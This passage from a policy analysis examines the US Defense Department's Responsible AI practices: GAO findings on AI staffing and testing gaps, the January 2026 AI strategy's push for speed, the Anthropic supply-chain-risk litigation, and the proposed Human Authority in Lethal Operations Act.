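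Components that lack AI experts can't easily find them elsewhere in DOD. In December 2023 GAO reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills. DOD had described the relevant types of job but had not finished marking them in its personnel databases. A component that wants to borrow an expert on testing AI therefore has no complete list to search, and the Pentagon can't confidently estimate how many more such experts it needs.

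The report made three recommendations, and GAO had closed none of them by September 2025:

| What GAO recommended in 2023 | DOD's response | Status in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for the remaining steps to define and identify the AI workforce | Planned new guidance, to be complete by the end of March 2027 | Open |
| Set a timeline for those steps | Planned to mark AI jobs in its databases by September 2026, but said it needed more money | Open |
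| Make the department's personnel plan consistent with its other plans on AI staff | Revised the plan and added pilot schemes for recruiting AI talent | Partially addressed |

Bot Mutiny reports that GAO still listed earlier recommendations on the AI workforce as open in May 2026. DOD had given GAO no further information since August 2024. Part of the remaining problem is that the revised personnel plan uses the terms "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", which both include people other than AI staff, so an office can't count its AI specialists by counting either group.

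### How much unevenness sharing could remove

Better sharing would help most where a team is willing to follow the guidance but doesn't know how. An official who has never seen a requirement based on the traceable principle could quickly copy a shared example. The requests for expertise suggest that such teams exist, but they are weak evidence of how many there are. Most people would accept free help whether or not they needed it, and officials who didn't mention sharing may have had all they needed or may not have known what would help them.

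The toolkit's history gives some reason to doubt that publishing more material would be enough. It had been public for nearly nineteen months when GAO's survey opened in June 2025, and four officials still reported requirements that did not align with the tenets. Some of their teams may have written their requirements before the toolkit existed, worked on networks where they couldn't use it, or never heard of it. But a manager who knows the guidance and leaves it out to meet a deadline won't add it because the website improves. That would take a superior who asks for the missing requirements, or a rule that withholds funding until they are included.

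Sharing resources could even widen the gaps between components for a while. If the CDAO published excellent contract clauses, a component with its own lawyers and data scientists could adapt them within weeks, while one with a single overworked Responsible AI lead might set them aside for later. To narrow the gaps, the division would have to send people to struggling components, which is difficult with a staff of three.

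Some differences should remain in any case. A program that orders spare parts doesn't need the same tests as a missile, and a laboratory prototype doesn't need the same monitoring as a system in daily use. Every team should aim to cover the same principles in a way that suits its system.

DOD could find out fairly cheaply how much of the problem is ignorance by lending an expert for a month to each of the four projects whose requirements did not align, then comparing the requirements before and after. If they improved quickly, DOD would have a strong case for filling the seven posts. If the teams agreed with the advice but still changed nothing, more toolkits probably wouldn't help, and senior officials would have to look at deadlines, budgets and who has the authority to require changes.

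## The January 2026 strategy and the dispute over speed and safeguards

Hegseth's AI strategy, a six-page memorandum dated January 9, 2026, set deadlines, tied money to results and created a board that can waive requirements (Department of War, 2026). He used nearly all of these measures to get AI into service sooner. The memorandum went to senior leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors, as Hicks's memorandum on Responsible AI had in 2021.

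### What the strategy orders

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to set the example. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Each project has one accountable leader and monthly progress reports.

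The main deadlines fell within six months:

| Deadline in 2026 | Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| February 8 | Military departments, combatant commands and agencies | Choose at least three projects to follow closely behind the seven |
| February 8 | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | Appoint an AI integration lead |
| March 10 | Every component | Submit a plan for hiring and developing AI staff |
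| April 9 | CDAO | Establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| July 8 | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services |
| July 9 | The seven projects | Give a first demonstration with users |

Other orders have no end date. The CDAO must get companies' latest models to users within 30 days of public release. It must also measure how much people use each AI system and what the system does for their missions. The department will base future funding mainly on those figures. A team that holds back its software for two months to collect woodland images will have no usage to report for that period.

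The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The same under secretary has supervised the CDAO, which leads Responsible AI, since August 2025, so one official oversees both that office and a board that could waive much of its guidance.

It is unclear how far the board's power extends. The tenets, the Pathway, and Directive 3000.09 are not statutes, although the directive has its own waiver procedure. The board could not waive the framework for assessing AI models, because Congress required it by statute.

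Parts of the strategy could help people who work on Responsible AI. Hegseth wants officials to more readily accept each other's authorities to operate, which the Marine Corps would need to get tools onto classified networks. But he offers this help to "pace-pushing leaders", so a program that tests for bias may not get priority. He also told components to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI staff, yet CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts in the Responsible AI Division.

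### A different meaning of "responsible"

Hegseth devoted one paragraph of the strategy to Responsible AI, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He kept the term and wrote that he was "clarifying" it. That wording is milder than the description in Defense One (2026), which counted "responsible AI" among the blockers that the strategy is meant to remove.

He demanded that DOD not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and that it use models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Both demands are about what DOD buys. The 2020 principles also cover how DOD personnel build, test and use a system, and who is accountable for it.

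The hypothetical drone software has no ideology, and its contractor might permit any lawful use, so it could satisfy both demands while missing most of the vehicles in woodland. Under the reliable principle, the team would still have to deal with that weakness.

Objectivity overlaps somewhat with the equitable principle, because both concern bias. But Hegseth wrote about responses to "user prompts", which suggests chatbots, and left the CDAO to work out how to measure objectivity. Such a benchmark seems hard to apply to a missile's target recognition software, which doesn't answer prompts.

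The demand about usage policies has had more visible consequences. Anthropic opposed the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, calling the label retaliation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but that an appeals court in a separate case upheld the Pentagon's position 2–1 on September 25, finding enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case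 Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

An "any lawful use" clause removes the company's limits on how DOD uses its model. DOD's AI principles add requirements beyond the law, so the department could still forbid some lawful uses of a model bought under such a clause. However, only the law and DOD's own rules and staff would then prevent a bad use, which makes the gaps GAO found more important.

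The 2020 principles appear to remain in force. Hegseth did not mention them, the tenets or the Pathway. GAO described the Pathway as still assigning responsibilities as of January 2026, and Directive 3000.09 still applies the principles to weapons. But Hegseth told the CDAO to make all existing AI policy guidance fit the strategy, so the guidance could change without anyone repealing the principles.

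Most of the principles would need little rewriting. None of them gives a company a say in how DOD uses its product, for example. The most likely conflict is between the reliable principle, which calls for testing throughout a system's life, and the 30-day target for new models. A new version may fail where the old one worked, so testers would have to repeat much of their work for each release. The target matters most for commercial language models, which DOD's 2024 testing manual does not cover.

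### The argument for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race that the side that learns faster will win, because commercial models improve within months and rivals can use them too. In January, he told SpaceX employees that the Pentagon runs on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", NPR reports. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Michael also said that "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

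In the strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment presumably means how closely an AI system does what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk, and the balance surely differs between systems, because the consequences of an error can range from a few minutes lost on a chatbot's poor memo to people killed by a missile that picks the wrong target.

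His argument also depends on mistakes being quick to find and fix. The strategy promises updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". In the camouflage example, a unit that can retrain its software within a week of meeting new netting is better off than one that waits a year for permission. But retraining that quickly depends on monitoring, which three of the ten officials GAO surveyed could not confirm. Some mistakes, such as a strike on the wrong building, also cannot be fixed by updating the software.

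There is some evidence that AI brings large gains. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*, an Associated Press story from May 2026, gives two examples:

- The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer people, according to a case study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
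- During the Iran war, Air Force special operations troops used AI "bots" to turn top secret intelligence into a version classified as secret within seconds, so that they could share it more easily with drone operators.

These examples support using AI, which GAO also favours, but they don't show that DOD needs fewer safeguards. The Georgetown centre published its study about two years before the AP story, so the Corps made its gains before Hegseth issued his strategy, and with people still making the crucial decisions. The bots' speed is impressive, but the story gives no error rate, and a mistake could expose a secret source to people not cleared to know about it.

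The evidence that Responsible AI guidance causes much of the delay is weak. Hegseth's list of areas with blockers includes data sharing, authorities to operate, contracting, hiring, and testing and certification. Testing is the most closely connected to the principles. But GAO found an understaffed division, a council that had stopped meeting for months, and projects without requirements aligned with the principles, which suggests that safeguards are often missing and so can't be slowing projects very much.

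Independent tests and senior reviews of weapons could cause longer delays, and a general who needs a drone this month may reasonably object to them. To judge whether the delays are justified, DOD would have to record how many days each test or review takes and how many serious faults it finds. GAO's survey was not designed to measure either.

### The argument from trust

GAO accepts much of Hegseth's premise about rivals. It began its October report by noting that adversaries and competitors were investing heavily in AI, then argued that DOD must develop AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it". The Pathway makes the same argument, that safeguards speed up adoption by giving people a reason to trust a system.

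Both sides therefore want fast adoption, but they disagree about whether time spent on safeguards delays it or speeds it up. A hypothetical unit deployed for twelve months illustrates the tradeoff. It could get the drone software immediately, but its analysts would use it on only 40% of missions because they dislike the false alarms. Or it could wait three months for better testing and fixes, after which the analysts would use it on 80%.

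If the number of missions is the same every month, the untested version gives the equivalent of 4.8 months of full use (12 × 0.4). The tested version gives 7.2 (9 × 0.8), so waiting is better, as it would be with any delay shorter than six months. But if the analysts would have used the untested version on 70% of missions, the unit would get 8.4 months of use by taking it immediately. And if the war lasted only three months, the tested version would arrive too late.

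Neither Hegseth nor GAO has published figures showing which case is more common. GAO did not compare how quickly troops adopted well-tested and poorly tested systems. Teams clearly start projects without all the safeguards planned in the Pathway, but that doesn't show how much troops use the systems or whether they would use them more if they were better tested.

The argument that trust speeds adoption has another weakness. People sometimes trust software for bad reasons, such as confident wording, a polished interface or an order from a superior. A tired analyst might accept every alert from a program that is usually wrong. If testing revealed that, the analyst ought to use the program less, and the safeguard would have worked by slowing adoption. The argument is a persuasive way to promote safeguards to a department in a hurry, but it leaves out that they should slow or stop the adoption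 of bad systems as well as speed up the adoption of good ones.

The usage figures that Hegseth ordered could help test both arguments. If systems with thorough testing and monitoring were used more a year after fielding, that would strengthen GAO's case but not prove it, because well-run teams probably test better and also build software that people like. Tying money to usage would also make the figures less reliable, since managers could raise them by telling staff to open the program every morning.

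### Cautious commanders and outside critics

Some senior officers want the confidence that the trust argument describes. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations. He could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but wanted confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it". His command was one of the ten components that GAO surveyed.

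Other leaders of the command described more modest uses. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, its top enlisted official, expected AI to take over administrative tasks. Melissa Johnson, who runs its purchasing, said AI should enhance an operator's judgement rather than replace it. When the AP asked about Bradley's remarks, a Pentagon official emphasised tools that help troops identify targets and strike them sooner.

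None of these leaders opposed using AI, so the disagreement is narrower than the headline suggests. Helen Toner, the interim director of the Georgetown centre, thought both descriptions were true, and told the AP that the public often underestimates how cautious the military is about new technology. Toner pointed out that commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire and civilian deaths.

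If Toner is right, commanders will demand some safeguards whether or not the Pentagon's civilian leaders do. Their demands would help most with faults they can see, such as too many false alarms, and less with poor training records, because commanders usually receive a system long after someone else has signed the contract.

NPR, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that AI researchers and international organisations have long called for strict regulation of AI in weapons that could become unpredictable or operate with little human control. These critics argue that such weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and make wars escalate quickly.

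Their argument, unlike GAO's, does not depend on safeguards speeding up adoption. A rule that keeps an unpredictable weapon out of service could be worth having even if an army loses some advantage. Possible escalation is another reason to doubt that faster is always better. If two rivals field weapons that react to each other before any officer can intervene, they may end up in a fight that neither side's leaders chose.

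Hegseth would presumably reply that a rival may field such weapons anyway, and that a country which holds back will lose. That is a serious objection to one country limiting itself, but a weaker one to rules that several countries accept and can check. The critics' case also covers only part of what GAO examined, since it applies strongly to a missile that selects its own targets but hardly at all to software that orders spare parts.

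### DOD's reply and GAO's request to Congress

DOD did not dispute GAO's conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that DOD responded with an email, which GAO summarized as indicating "concurrence with both of our recommendations". Agreeing was easy because a council charter and a staffing plan for one small division would hardly interfere with Hegseth's strategy and would not force any project to change its requirements.

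NPR asked the Pentagon when it would make the changes and got no response. EconoTimes reports that GAO will update the status of the recommendations once it has confirmed what DOD has done. Neither GAO nor DOD appears to have announced any progress since October 22, though six weeks is a short time for a federal department to act on recommendations.

GAO suggested that Congress consider directing DOD to carry out GAO's older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. According to GAO, DOD had only partially agreed with the recommendation to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. Hegseth's order for AI hiring plans gives the department a new reason to finish this work.

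DOD can leave a GAO recommendation open for years, as it has with these. If Congress put the same task into law with a deadline, the department would be breaking the law by ignoring it, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The order would need to be specific enough to check, such as "publish the directive on components' AI responsibilities by April 2027," because an order to "improve collaboration" would achieve little.

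### What S. 4697 would require

A Senate bill would turn much of the Responsible AI guidance for weapons into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on June 8, four months before GAO published its report. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. Its main requirements are:

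- The design, testing, purchase and use of AI in these weapons must be consistent with the five principles and the Pathway.
- DOD must name a commander who is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.
- The weapon must keep records of target data, its decision logic and the operator's actions, so that people can review an attack afterwards.
- DOD must have procedures to monitor each weapon continuously, "to the greatest extent possible".
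- If an uncrewed weapon loses communications, it must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator has not already chosen.
- DOD must test every covered weapon, whatever purchasing route it takes and whether or not it is on the test office's oversight list.

The testing rule would close the gap that leaves most fast-track projects outside the test office's oversight, but it would not give the office more staff. If any of the three projects whose officials answered "don't know" in GAO's review is a covered weapon, the monitoring rule would require DOD to decide how to monitor it.

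The bill uses the versions of the principles and the Pathway that were in effect on January 1, 2025, before Hegseth took office, so later DOD revisions would not change what the law required of these weapons. That would protect the principles from being weakened, but it would also fix in law the Pathway, a 2022 list of tasks for DOD offices that was not written as a standard for missiles. To make up for this, the bill would have the CDAO help write "concrete, testable requirements," as Directive 3000.09 does.

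Much of the rest also comes from the directive, including the requirement that senior officials approve autonomous weapons and the exemption for semi-autonomous ones. An approved weapon would need a new review only if DOD materially changed its algorithms, targets or setting, but that could still be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's wish for new models every few weeks.

Most of the bill would not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. The hypothetical drone software would be exempt on two of those grounds. Of the ten projects in GAO's survey, the bill would probably cover only those that are part of a weapon, and it would not help an intelligence agency whose analysis software has poor requirements. A separate section would apply to DOD's AI more broadly and ban certain uses, such as tracking people for exercising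 their constitutional rights.

Some of the drafting needs work. The accountable commander is defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, which, read literally, could mean a general far from the battle. The Secretary would also have to stop using any weapon he could not certify as compliant, yet the plan for fixing it may include a justification for continuing to use it. Senators would have to decide whether such a weapon could stay in use.

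The Senate sent the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. It probably has little chance of becoming law on its own while the administration is arguing for fewer limits. Senators could try to add parts of it to the yearly defence authorization act, which is harder for a president to veto. The testing and monitoring rules would be good candidates because they would help catch faulty weapons without restricting how commanders may lawfully use sound ones.
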